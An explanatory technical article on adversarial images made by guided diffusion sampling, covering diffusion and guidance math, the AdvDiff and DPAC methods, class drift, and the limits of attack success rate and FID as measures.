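# Adversarial images made by guided diffusion sampling: how they are generated, whether they keep their true class, and what they show about a classifier

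## Adversarial images and diffusion models: the background

Guided diffusion sampling can produce realistic images that an image classifier misclassifies. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an image over many small steps. An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class, such as "mushroom" or "panda", from a fixed list. To make an adversarial image, a researcher runs the diffusion model and slightly shifts the unfinished image during sampling to raise the classifier's probability for a wrong class. If the method works, the finished image shows a mushroom, for example, but the classifier under attack (the victim classifier) gives it another label.

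The first methods of this kind, including AdvDiffuser, DiffAttack and AdvDiff, date from 2023. NatADiff followed in 2025. Researchers use such images to attack classifiers and the defences built around them, and to find out which mistakes a classifier is prone to. Both uses require the image to still show the class the researcher asked for. If the steering has turned a mushroom into something else, the classifier's new label may be correct.

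### What a classifier computes

An image classifier $f$ takes the pixel values of an image $x$, computes one score for each class on its list, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The label $f(x)$ is the class with the highest probability. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of this research, usually choose among 1,000 classes. The list has no entry for "none of these", so the classifier returns a label even for a picture of static.

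Each probability also has a gradient with respect to the pixels: one number per pixel, equal to the rate at which the probability rises as that pixel gets brighter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used such a gradient to change a photograph by adding

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the training cost, which is high when a network with weights $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. Every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$, whichever way raises the cost. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image, these changes made the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet mislabel a photograph of a panda. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that the classifier's answer went from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%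 confidence.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to the number of inputs. If a linear unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, a perturbation of this form changes its output by $\epsilon m n$. The change in output grows with $n$, even though no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

The limit on pixel changes restricts the attacker and also keeps the correct label the same. Because the original photograph showed a panda and people cannot see the difference, the altered one still shows a panda, and nobody has to check its label.

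### Bounded, unrestricted and natural examples

Without an original photograph to stay close to, the correct label has to come from somewhere else. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, use an oracle $O(x)$, an ideal human labeller who gives the correct class of any image. The class $O(x)$ is the true class of the picture. With its help they define three sets of errors:

- A bounded adversarial example (their word is "constrained") is a natural image $x$ plus a change $\delta$ such that $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$ and $f(x+\delta) \ne O(x+\delta)$. The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change. For $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any single pixel value.
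- An unrestricted adversarial example ("unconstrained") is any allowable image with $f(x) \ne O(x)$.
- A natural adversarial example is an unaltered natural image with $f(x) \ne O(x)$.

The sets are nested. A natural example is a bounded one with $\delta = 0$, and every bounded example is also unrestricted.

Natural adversarial examples are ordinary test images that a classifier gets wrong. The standard collection is ImageNet-A, which comes from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) and holds 7,500 photographs in 200 of the ImageNet classes. Its makers ran a ResNet-50 classifier over photographs that users had uploaded and tagged, then discarded every picture that the classifier got right or got wrong only with low confidence (*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, 2021). They also removed by hand any pictures that showed several objects. Many natural adversarial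 examples fool several classifiers. A common explanation is that the classifiers have learned the same misleading cue. Collins and colleagues give the example of a classifier that relies on open water to recognise sharks and so fails on a shark lying on sand.

Some definitions of "adversarial" exclude a misclassified photograph that a researcher merely found. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a systematisation of research on attackers' knowledge, require that somebody crafted the input specifically to cause the error. Other definitions add a condition on what people can perceive.

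Definitions also differ on which inputs the oracle labels. Collins and colleagues let it label every allowable input. They take the unrestricted definition from *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018), which defines the oracle only on images that look realistic to people. Under the 2018 definition, a smeared picture of no recognisable object can't be an adversarial example, whereas under the wider definition the oracle must still give it a class. The narrower domain suits generated images better, because generators sometimes produce pictures that people cannot classify.

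### The intended class and the true class

A program that searches through thousands of images has no ideal human labeller to check them, so Song and colleagues used the generator to provide a substitute.

Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a random vector $z$ into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. Their generator $g(z, y)$ also receives the intended class $y$. If the generator were ideal, every image would show its intended class, so $O(g(z,y)) = y$. An attacker could then find unrestricted adversarial examples by looking for $z$ and $y$ with $f(g(z,y)) \ne y$. Song and colleagues knew that their generator was not ideal, so they had people label the results.

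Later authors kept the substitute and moved it into the definition. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) quotes the oracle definition and then simplifies the task to finding a $z$ for which the classifier does not return the requested class. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, define the whole set as

$$A_{\mathrm{UAE}} = \{x \in \mathcal{G}(z_{\mathrm{adv}}, y) \mid y \ne f(x)\},$$

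where $\mathcal{G}$ is the generator and $z_{\mathrm{adv}}$ the input that the attacker has manipulated. The oracle is gone from the formula, although their text still asks that people see the picture as class $y$.

When $O(x) = y$, the conditions $f(x) \ne y$ and $f(x) \ne O(x)$ are the same condition. When $O(x) \ne y$, nothing guarantees that they agree. Suppose that somebody asks a generator for a wolf:

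| What people see | Classifier's label | Success by $f(x) \ne y$? | Error by $f(x) \ne O(x)$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | wolf | no | no |
| wolf | husky | yes | yes |
| husky | husky | yes | no |
| husky | wolf | no | yes |
| husky | fox | yes | yes, but the error is on a husky |
| no recognisable animal | husky | yes | no correct label exists |

The last four rows are cases of class drift, in which the true class of the finished picture differs from the intended class, or people can't assign the picture a class. The third row is the most serious case, because the experiment records a successful attack even though the classifier is right.

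An attack that pushes a picture towards "husky" can succeed by drawing a husky, so the push that changes the classifier's output may also change the image's true class. Drift is therefore not random, and can't be treated as a small, constant source of noise. Dai and colleagues call the resulting images flipped-label examples and point out that they can't be detected from the attack success rate, which is the share of generated images that the classifier assigns to a class other than the intended one. They attribute the problem to GANs and expect diffusion models to produce hardly any flipped-label examples.

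The attack success rate is therefore only an upper limit on the share of images that show the intended class and that the classifier gets wrong. In a hypothetical case where the success rate is 90% but 30% of the successful images no longer show the intended class, only 63% of all the images meet both conditions.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the form of diffusion model on which the attacks build. Training begins with the destruction of real images. Starting from an image $x_0$, the procedure adds a little Gaussian noise at each of $T$ steps, with $T = 1000$ in their experiments. Step $t$ shrinks the current image by a factor $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}$ and adds noise of variance $\beta_t$, which rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over the sequence. There is a shortcut to any step:

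$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s).$$

At the last step the factor in front of the original image is about 0.006, so almost nothing of the picture survives.

A neural network $\varepsilon_\theta$ then learns to predict the noise. Each round of training draws an image, a step $t$ and some noise $\varepsilon$ at random, mixes the image and noise into $x_t$, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error $\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$.

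To generate a new image, one starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards. Each step removes part of the predicted noise and puts back a smaller amount of fresh noise $z$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t z, \qquad \alpha_t = 1-\beta_t.$$

The number $\sigma_t$ sets the size of the fresh noise, and the final step adds none. A common variant, DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), can leave out the fresh noise. The starting noise then determines the finished image, and good results need far fewer steps.

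At any sampling step, the noise prediction also gives an estimate of the final image, $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. This estimate is usually worse than the image that the full sequence of steps produces. It is still useful to an attacker, because a classifier trained only on clean images can process the estimate but would fail on the noisy $x_t$.

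The predicted noise has another interpretation, and guidance rests on it. Let $p(x_t)$ be the probability density of images noised to step $t$. The gradient $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$, known as the score, points in the direction in which $x_t$ becomes more probable. The network's prediction is the score with its sign reversed and rescaled, a relation that recent work such as *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (2026) states as

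$$\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \approx -\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t).$$

Removing predicted noise thus moves an image towards more probable images. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) describes this process in continuous time. One stochastic differential equation turns images into noise, and a reverse-time equation, which needs only the score, turns noise into images. Adding another gradient to the score can influence what the model generates.

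Running all these steps on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that generating 50,000 samples with an earlier pixel-based model took about five days on one high-end graphics processor. They trained an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into an image. Diffusion then runs only on latents, and a single pass through the decoder produces the image. At a downsampling factor of 8, for example, a 256 by 256 image becomes a 32 by 32 latent. They also let the network take a class label or a text prompt as an extra input. In the attack literature, "latent" can also mean the noisy array $x_t$ of a model that works directly on pixels.

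### Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance

By Bayes' theorem, the score for images of a particular class $y$ splits into two parts:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t}\log p(y \mid x_t).$$

The diffusion model supplies $\nabla\log p(x_t)$, which keeps the sample among plausible images. A classifier can supply $\nabla\log p(y \mid x_t)$, which moves the sample towards images that the classifier assigns to $y$. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, turned this into a practical method, classifier guidance. They trained a classifier $p_\phi$ on noised images and replaced the noise prediction at each DDIM step. With an explicit guidance scale $s$, the replacement is

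$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y \mid x_t).$$

In the sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, classifier guidance shifts the mean of the step by $s\Sigma\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y \mid x_t)$, where $\Sigma$ is the variance of that step and the scale $s$ sets the strength of the guidance. Raising $s$ amounts to replacing $p_\phi(y \mid x_t)$ with a rescaled $p_\phi(y \mid x_t)^s$, which concentrates the samples on images for which the classifier gives $y$ a high probability.

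Dhariwal and Nichol used a classifier to guide a diffusion model that had no class input of its own. At a guidance scale of 1, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the desired class, but the images did not look like that class, which in their example was Pembroke Welsh corgi. At a scale of 10, the images did look like corgis, and the classifier's probabilities for samples in general rose to nearly 100%. The classifier's probability was therefore a poor guide to what an image showed, even though the classifier had been trained on noisy images and nobody was trying to fool it.

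Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, objected to the classifier partly on these grounds. Sampling along a classifier's gradient, they wrote, can pass for a gradient-based adversarial attack on that classifier. Their alternative trains one diffusion network both with and without class labels, by replacing the label with an empty token $\varnothing$ for a random share of the training images. Sampling then uses

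$$\tilde\varepsilon = (1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - w\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing).$$

This equals the prediction for class $y$ plus $w$ times the difference the label makes to the prediction. At $w = 0$ the model draws class $y$ without exaggeration, and a larger $w$ exaggerates whatever distinguishes that class from images in general. Collins and colleagues instead write $\omega$ for $1+w$, so their $\omega = 1$ corresponds to $w = 0$.

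Classifier-free guidance usually gives better pictures than classifier guidance. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), this is because a classifier can ignore most of an image as long as it predicts the label correctly, while a class-conditional diffusion model has to assign high probability to the image's full structure. Neither kind of guidance samples exactly from the true distribution of images of class $y$. Collins and colleagues warn that both force the sample into regions where the label is more probable, and so off the path that the diffusion equations prescribe.

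AdvDiff and NatADiff use two kinds of guidance. Classifier-free guidance moves the sample towards the intended class, while adversarial guidance uses a classifier's gradient to move it towards a wrong class.

### What the Fréchet inception distance measures

Papers on generated images usually report their quality as a Fréchet inception distance (FID). To compute it, one passes a set of generated images and a set of reference images through Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, and records the network's internal features for each image. The features of each set have a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and with $g$ for generated and $r$ for reference

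$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_g - \mu_r\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big).$$

Lower values mean that the sets are closer. FID depends on both how convincing the images are and how varied they are. When Dhariwal and Nichol applied classifier guidance to a class-conditional ImageNet model, FID fell from 10.94 without guidance to 4.59 at a scale of 1, then rose to 9.11 at a scale of 10. It rose because the images had become too similar to one another, even though their fidelity kept improving.

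The score also depends on the reference set. Ho and colleagues obtained a score of 3.17 for one of their models against the training images and 5.24 against the test images. Scores from different papers are comparable only if they were computed against the same reference set.

FID scores a set of images without using their labels. If a generator produces a convincing husky instead of a wolf, the score need not get worse, as long as the reference set also contains huskies. A low FID is therefore weak evidence that $O(x) = y$. Ho and Salimans also worried that classifier guidance might improve FID only because it is adversarial against classifiers like the one FID uses. Their own method reached a similar trade-off between quality and variety without any classifier gradient, so adversarial guidance cannot be the only way to get a good FID.

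### From GANs to diffusion models

The 2018 attack by Song and colleagues kept the trained GAN fixed and searched for an input vector $z$ that would produce an adversarial image. It minimised a sum of three terms. The first fell as the victim's probability for the wrong class rose. The second penalised $z$ for moving far from a randomly drawn starting point, which kept the images varied. The third used an auxiliary classifier, trained along with the GAN, to keep the image in its intended class. This third term relied on the hypothesis that the auxiliary classifier and the victim were relatively uncorrelated. If both made the same mistakes, the term would have failed to exclude images that had left the intended class.

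Song and colleagues ran experiments on handwritten digits, house numbers and the gender of faces, partly because human labellers find these tasks unambiguous. The classifiers they fooled included some with certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee against small changes. For one of these classifiers, no attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) could succeed on more than 5.8% of the digit images. It still misread newly generated digits, because the guarantee covered only small changes to existing images. Song and colleagues noted that these errors did not contradict the guarantee.

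The approach scaled badly to ImageNet. Dai and colleagues found the original type of GAN too weak there, so they used the larger BigGAN and SAGAN for comparison. They attribute the problem to shifting the GAN's input vector along a classifier's gradient, because the generator trains only on ordinary random vectors and a shifted vector is no longer one of these. The vector also has few dimensions, so a small shift can change the picture a great deal. The result may be distorted or belong to the wrong class.

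A diffusion model spreads the interference over many steps and applies it to an array with many more dimensions. AdvDiffuser (2023) adds an adversarial perturbation at every denoising step. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) describes it as apparently the first and only way of generating new adversarial images with a diffusion model, although AdvDiff also dates from 2024. DiffAttack (2023) starts from an existing photograph, finds the latent that would reproduce it, and alters that latent. Dai and colleagues objected that these methods still used the gradient steps of pixel-bounded attacks and so harmed image quality, and they derived AdvDiff from classifier guidance instead. *Deceptive Diffusion* trained a new diffusion model on already attacked images, so that ordinary sampling produces adversarial images. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogues eighteen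 papers on diffusion-based attacks against image classifiers.

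## Steering each sampling step with the classifier's gradient

At every sampling step, AdvDiff guides the image first towards the intended class and then towards a wrong one. It retrains neither the diffusion model nor the victim classifier. The attacker must be able to compute the victim's gradients, so in the basic attack the victim is also the surrogate classifier.

### The AdvDiff algorithm

The attacker chooses an intended class $y$, a wrong class $y_a$, the strength $w$ of the classifier-free guidance, two adversarial scales $s$ and $a$, the number of sampling steps $T$ and the number of passes $N$. For a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, Dai and colleagues give this procedure:

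1. Draw the starting noise $x_T$ from a standard Gaussian distribution.
2. At step $t$, sample $x_{t-1}$ with ordinary classifier-free guidance towards the intended class.
3. Write $h(x) = \nabla_x \log p_f(y_a \mid x)$ for the gradient of the victim's log-probability for the wrong class. Compute it at $x_{t-1}$ and shift the image:
$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\, h(x_{t-1}).$$
The next denoising step starts from the shifted image.
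4. After the last step, classify the finished image $x_0$. Compute the gradient once more, at $x_0$, and use it to correct the starting noise:
$$x_T \leftarrow x_T + a\,\bar\sigma_T^2\, h(x_0).$$
5. If the victim labels $x_0$ as $y_a$, store the image.
6. Go back to step 2 with the corrected noise, until $N$ passes are complete, and return the stored image.

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise added at step $t$, and $\bar\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the total noise in $x_T$, which is very close to 1. A later success overwrites an earlier one, and a run with no successes returns nothing. The settings for ImageNet were $N = 5$, $s = 0.7$ and $a = 0.5$.

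An untargeted version needs no $y_a$. It replaces the gradient in step 3 with $-\nabla \log p_f(y \mid x_{t-1})$, which moves the image in the direction that most quickly lowers the classifier's probability for the intended class. Dai and colleagues found that targeting a specific wrong class was more effective.

The ImageNet experiments used a latent diffusion model and 200 steps of the DDIM sampler. When DDIM adds no fresh noise, $\sigma_t$ is zero and the shift in step 3 vanishes. The DDIM version of the algorithm therefore puts the gradient into the noise prediction. It uses Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guidance formula, but with an ordinary classifier and a wrong class.

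### Deriving the added term

Suppose that the unguided sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. To draw it on the condition that the classifier's answer is $y_a$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, y, y_a) = \frac{p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, y)\; p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1})}{p(y_a \mid x_t)}.$$

The denominator does not depend on $x_{t-1}$, so it is a constant. The classifier's term is a complicated function of the image, and a first-order expansion around $\mu$ replaces it with a straight line:

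$$\log p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1}) \approx \log p_f(y_a \mid \mu) + (x_{t-1}-\mu)^\top g, \qquad g = h(\mu).$$

Adding this to the logarithm of the Gaussian and completing the square gives

$$-\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + (x_{t-1}-\mu)^\top g = -\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu-\sigma_t^2 g\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The result is a Gaussian with the same variance and a mean shifted by $\sigma_t^2 g$. For the same $g$, a noisier step gets a larger shift because the next sample is less certain.

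The algorithm departs from this derivation in two ways. It multiplies the shift by $s$, although only $s = 1$ follows from Bayes' theorem. It also computes the gradient at the sampled $x_{t-1}$ instead of at $\mu$, on the grounds that the two are close.

The expansion is accurate only if the gradient hardly changes over a distance of about $\sigma_t$. Dhariwal and Nichol, whose derivation AdvDiff follows, assumed this by taking the classifier's log-probability to have low curvature compared with the inverse of the variance. They considered the assumption reasonable in the limit of infinitely many steps, where the variance goes to zero. Their classifier was also trained on noisy images. The assumption is less safe for an ordinary classifier, whose gradient can change abruptly from one noise level to the next.

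To derive the correction to the starting noise, Dai and colleagues repeat the argument with $x_T$ in place of $x_{t-1}$ and expand around $x_0$. This expansion is hard to justify because $x_T$ is almost pure noise and $x_0$ is a finished picture, so they are not close together. Dhariwal and Nichol remark in a footnote that the starting noise stays nearly Gaussian even when conditioned on a class, so exact conditioning would hardly change $x_T$. The correction makes more sense as a search heuristic that uses each finished picture to adjust the starting noise for the next one. In AdvDiff's tests, more passes raised the success rate but also disturbed the distribution of the starting noise and lowered image quality, and Dai and colleagues recommend keeping $N$ small.

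### One step in numbers

Take a single value in the unfinished image, at a step with variance $\sigma_t^2 = 0.04$. If the scale is 0.7 and the gradient at this value is 2, the shift is

$$0.04 \times 0.7 \times 2 = 0.056.$$

The fresh noise at the same step has a standard deviation of 0.2, more than three times the shift. To first order, the shift raises the log-probability of the wrong class by $2 \times 0.056 = 0.112$, which multiplies the probability by about 1.12. These gains add up to a large effect over thousands of values and many steps, while the random noise has no preferred direction.

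The next denoising step undoes part of the shift. In terms of the score, a step with noise variance $\beta$ maps $x$ to $(x + \beta\,\nabla\log p(x))/\sqrt{1-\beta}$. Suppose that the noisy images of the intended class follow a bell curve with variance $v$ in the direction of the push. A shift of size $d$ then changes the score by $-d/v$, and after the step what remains of it is

$$d\,\frac{1-\beta/v}{\sqrt{1-\beta}}.$$

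With $\beta = 0.04$, a shift of 0.056 shrinks to 0.055 if the bell curve is wide ($v = 1$) and to 0.029 if it is narrow ($v = 0.08$). The diffusion model thus leaves a shift nearly intact where images of the intended class vary a lot, and removes much of it where they hardly vary.

According to Dai and colleagues, denoising in earlier attacks removes the injected gradients as if they were noise, so the attacker has to inject larger ones, which lowers image quality. Their own attack, AdvDiff, also produces worse images if its scales are too large. It produced pictures with noisy textures at $s = 10$ and noisy pictures at $a = 10$.

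### Which distribution the sampler draws from

Dai and colleagues describe their adversarial examples as samples from $p(x \mid y, f(x) \ne y)$. This is the distribution of images of class $y$, cut down to the region where the classifier is wrong:

$$p(x \mid y, f(x) \ne y) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) \ne y]}{P(f(x) \ne y \mid y)}.$$

Sampling images of class $y$ that the classifier gets wrong requires no gradient. One can generate images of class $y$ and keep those that the classifier mislabels. If its error rate on the generated images is 1%, this takes about 100 generated images for each one kept.

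A gradient with scale $s$ aims at a different distribution, a tilted one proportional to $p(x \mid y)\,p_f(y_a \mid x)^s$. It has no sharp cut-off, and it favours images on which the classifier is confident of the wrong class. Some of the most confident cases may be images that really do show the wrong class. Consider a hypothetical generator that, when asked for a wolf, produces three kinds of image:

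| Kind of image | Share without guidance | Classifier's probability for "husky" | Share under the stated target | Share under the tilt, $s=1$ | Share under the tilt, $s=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf, correctly labelled | 94% | 0.01 | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| wolf, labelled "husky" | 5% | 0.60 | 83% | 61% | 30% |
| husky, labelled "husky" | 1% | 0.98 | 17% | 20% | 70% |

Raising the scale from 1 to 5 lifts the attack success rate from 81% to almost 100%. Over the same range, the share of images that show a wolf and fool the classifier falls by half. The tilt favors the rare huskies most because the classifier labels them correctly and therefore confidently. Even the stated target contains some huskies, since $y$ in $p(x \mid y)$ is the class requested from the generator, not necessarily the class the image shows.

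The sampler does not draw from the tilted distribution either. The research on this point mostly concerns classifier-free guidance, but the difficulty is the same. At any single noise level, the guided direction is exactly the score of a tilted density, but *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) points out that the sampler does not necessarily pass through these densities one after another. This is because, as *What does guidance do?* (2024) puts it, adding noise and tilting "do not commute", meaning that tilting a distribution and then adding noise gives a different result from doing the two in the reverse order.

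There is one exception. With a scale of 1 and a classifier that is exact at every noise level, guidance gives the true conditional density, as *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) notes. AdvDiff meets neither condition. To sample from the stated target, the added term at each step would have to be the gradient of

$$\log P\big(f(x_0) \ne y \mid x_t, y\big),$$

where the probability is the chance that the classifier will get the finished image wrong if sampling continues from $x_t$ without further interference. AdvDiff uses the classifier's output on the unfinished image instead, which is much cheaper to compute and can be very different.

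The class-conditional part of the algorithm adds its own bias because it uses classifier-free guidance with a weight above zero. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 proof by Bradley and Nakkiran that guided sampling with fresh noise and guided DDIM sampling produce different distributions, neither of which is the tilted distribution. In *What does guidance do?*, strong guidance made the samples less varied and moved them towards the edge of the class. Pfrommer and colleagues derive an exact formula for a simplified model made of Gaussian distributions. In this model, guidance exaggerates the features of a class and concentrates the samples around the image that the sampler would produce from a starting noise of zero. Pfrommer and colleagues also found both effects in large image models.

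AdvDiff is therefore better understood as a search that starts near $p(x \mid y)$ than as a sampler for a known distribution. Its images cannot be used to estimate how often a classifier misclassifies wolves, or to determine which of those errors are most common.

### Classifiers on noisy images and the clean-image estimate

Ordinary classifier guidance requires a classifier trained specifically to handle noisy inputs, as *Generative Models* explains. A victim classifier is usually trained only on clean photographs. In *GradCheck* (2024), a classifier trained on clean images correctly classified 99.2% of clean validation images but only 26.65% of the noisy images that occur during diffusion. A classifier with the same architecture, trained on the noisy images, correctly classified 64.1% of them, which is a good result given that the noisiest third have no visible structure.

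Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, examined how the failure sets in. They trained two classifiers to recognise one yes-or-no attribute in small photographs of faces, the first on clean images and the second on noised ones. The accuracy of the first fell to the level of random guessing before a quarter of the noising steps were over. They then took pairs of images from neighbouring steps, with the same noise pattern in both, and compared the gradients:

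$$S_g = \frac{\|\nabla f(x_t) - \nabla f(x_{t-1})\|}{\|x_t - x_{t-1}\|}.$$

The first classifier's gradients changed far more between neighbouring steps than the second's. Such unstable gradients push the image in different directions from one step to the next, so much of the guidance cancels out. A large $S_g$ also indicates high curvature, which the derivation of AdvDiff's shift assumes is negligible.

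Dai and colleagues had the same problem. Their guidance had little effect in the early steps because the victim classifier could not classify the noisy images, and they suggest training a separate one that can. For their ImageNet experiments, they list a range of $(0, 0.2]$ for the guided steps, which later authors interpret as the last fifth of the sampling process, when the image is nearly clean.

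The alternative is to give the classifier $\hat{x}_0$, the estimate of the finished picture that each noise prediction provides. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) does this with Tweedie's formula, in which the estimate is the expected value $\hat{x}_0 = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]$, the average of all the clean images that could have led to $x_t$, each weighted by its probability. Late in sampling these images are nearly identical, so their average is sharp, but early on they differ so much that the average is a blur that resembles none of them. The classifier's output for the average image also generally differs from its average output over the possible images, so the method is still an approximation.

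The gradient now has to pass back through the diffusion network as well as the classifier:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_f(y_a \mid \hat{x}_0) = \left(\frac{\partial \hat{x}_0}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat{x}_0}\log p_f(y_a \mid \hat{x}_0).$$

For an exact denoiser, the matrix of derivatives equals $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$ times the covariance of the possible clean images. The matrix suppresses any part of the gradient along which those images do not differ, such as a fine pixel pattern that no photograph would contain. The extra pass through the diffusion network uses a lot of memory.

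In Vaeth and colleagues' experiments, the estimate restored most of the lost accuracy and made the gradients much more stable, though less stable than the noise-trained classifier's. Averaging gradients over many steps closed most of the remaining gap, especially in the less noisy half of the process.

Better gradients can also work against an attacker, who needs to raise the victim's probability for the wrong class without making the image look like that class. Stronger guidance from Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained classifier produced more recognisable corgis. If a classifier of this quality guided the sampler towards "husky", the sampler would probably draw a husky. The gradients of ordinary classifiers may suit an attack because they depend less on what people see.

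### DPAC: removing the part of the push that changes density

A strong push along the classifier's gradient degrades the image even late in sampling. *DPAC* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) attributes the damage to the part of the gradient parallel to the score $q = \nabla\log p_t$, which points towards more probable images at each noise level. The parallel part makes the image more or less probable, while the part at right angles to the score moves it among images of equal probability density. *DPAC* removes the parallel part.

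Their argument starts from a continuous-time sampler with an additional push $u_t$. Girsanov's theorem compares random processes that differ only in their drift. Here it gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{P}^u \,\|\, \mathcal{P}^0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^1 \|u_t\|^2\,dt.$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of sampling paths with and without the push, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. The finished images cannot diverge more than the paths that lead to them, so the total squared push limits how far guidance can change the distribution of finished images. With some further assumptions, it also limits the FID between guided and unguided images.

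It follows that an attacker should obtain a given gain with the smallest possible push. Lee and colleagues restrict the search to pushes that leave the density of the images unchanged, which is the case when $\nabla\cdot(p_t u_t) = 0$. Finding the best push of this kind is infeasible for images, so their algorithm, DPAC, starts with the classifier's gradient $w_t$ and removes only its component along the score:

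$$u_t = w_t - \frac{\langle w_t, q\rangle}{\langle q, q\rangle}\,q.$$

The algorithm then rescales the result to length 1, multiplies it by a chosen step size, and adds it to the image after the denoising step. It does this only in the last 20% of the sampling steps, and the step size grows towards the end.

The projection only partly achieves what the theory requires. Since $\nabla\cdot(p_t u_t) = p_t(\nabla\cdot u_t + u_t \cdot q)$, removing the component along the score eliminates the second term in the bracket and leaves the first. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some change in density can remain. Some change has to remain for the attack to work, so DPAC can only make it smaller or less harmful. The attack success rate depends only on the distribution of the finished images, so a push that preserved this distribution exactly would leave the success rate as it was without guidance.

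Lee and colleagues tested DPAC against their own reimplementation of AdvDiff, which used the raw gradient and otherwise the same procedure. Each method generated 1,300 images, 13 for each of the first 100 ImageNet classes, with ResNet-50 as both surrogate and victim:

| Guidance scale | Raw gradient: success | Raw gradient: FID | DPAC: success | DPAC: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 35.35 | 50.1% | 35.74 |
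| 1 | 100% | 34.98 | 97.9% | 34.58 |
| 2 | 100% | 34.66 | 100% | 33.90 |
| 5 | 100% | 39.90 | 99.9% | 35.09 |
| 10 | 100% | 69.37 | 99.6% | 44.89 |

At a scale of 10, the raw gradient corrupted colours, textures and shapes, while DPAC's pictures kept a coherent structure. But an attacker doesn't need such a large scale, because the raw gradient already succeeds on 97.1% of the images at 0.5. DPAC succeeds only half as often at that scale, so the component it removes must have contributed much of the raw gradient's success. When both methods succeed on about 97% or 98% of images, the FID is 35.35 for the raw gradient and 34.58 for DPAC.

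A gap of less than one point means little with 1,300 images, even though both methods started from the same noise. Another test in the paper gives a rough idea of how much scores vary. Lee and colleagues ran DPAC with two ways of measuring angles that differ only by a constant factor at each step. The factor cancels in the projection, so the two versions are mathematically almost identical, but their FID scores at a scale of 10 were 35.05 and 34.74.

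Lee and colleagues also report that DPAC used about 66% less energy than the raw gradient at every scale. They measured the energy before the rescaling to length 1, so the figure does not mean DPAC changes the image less. The gains shrank for stronger classifiers.

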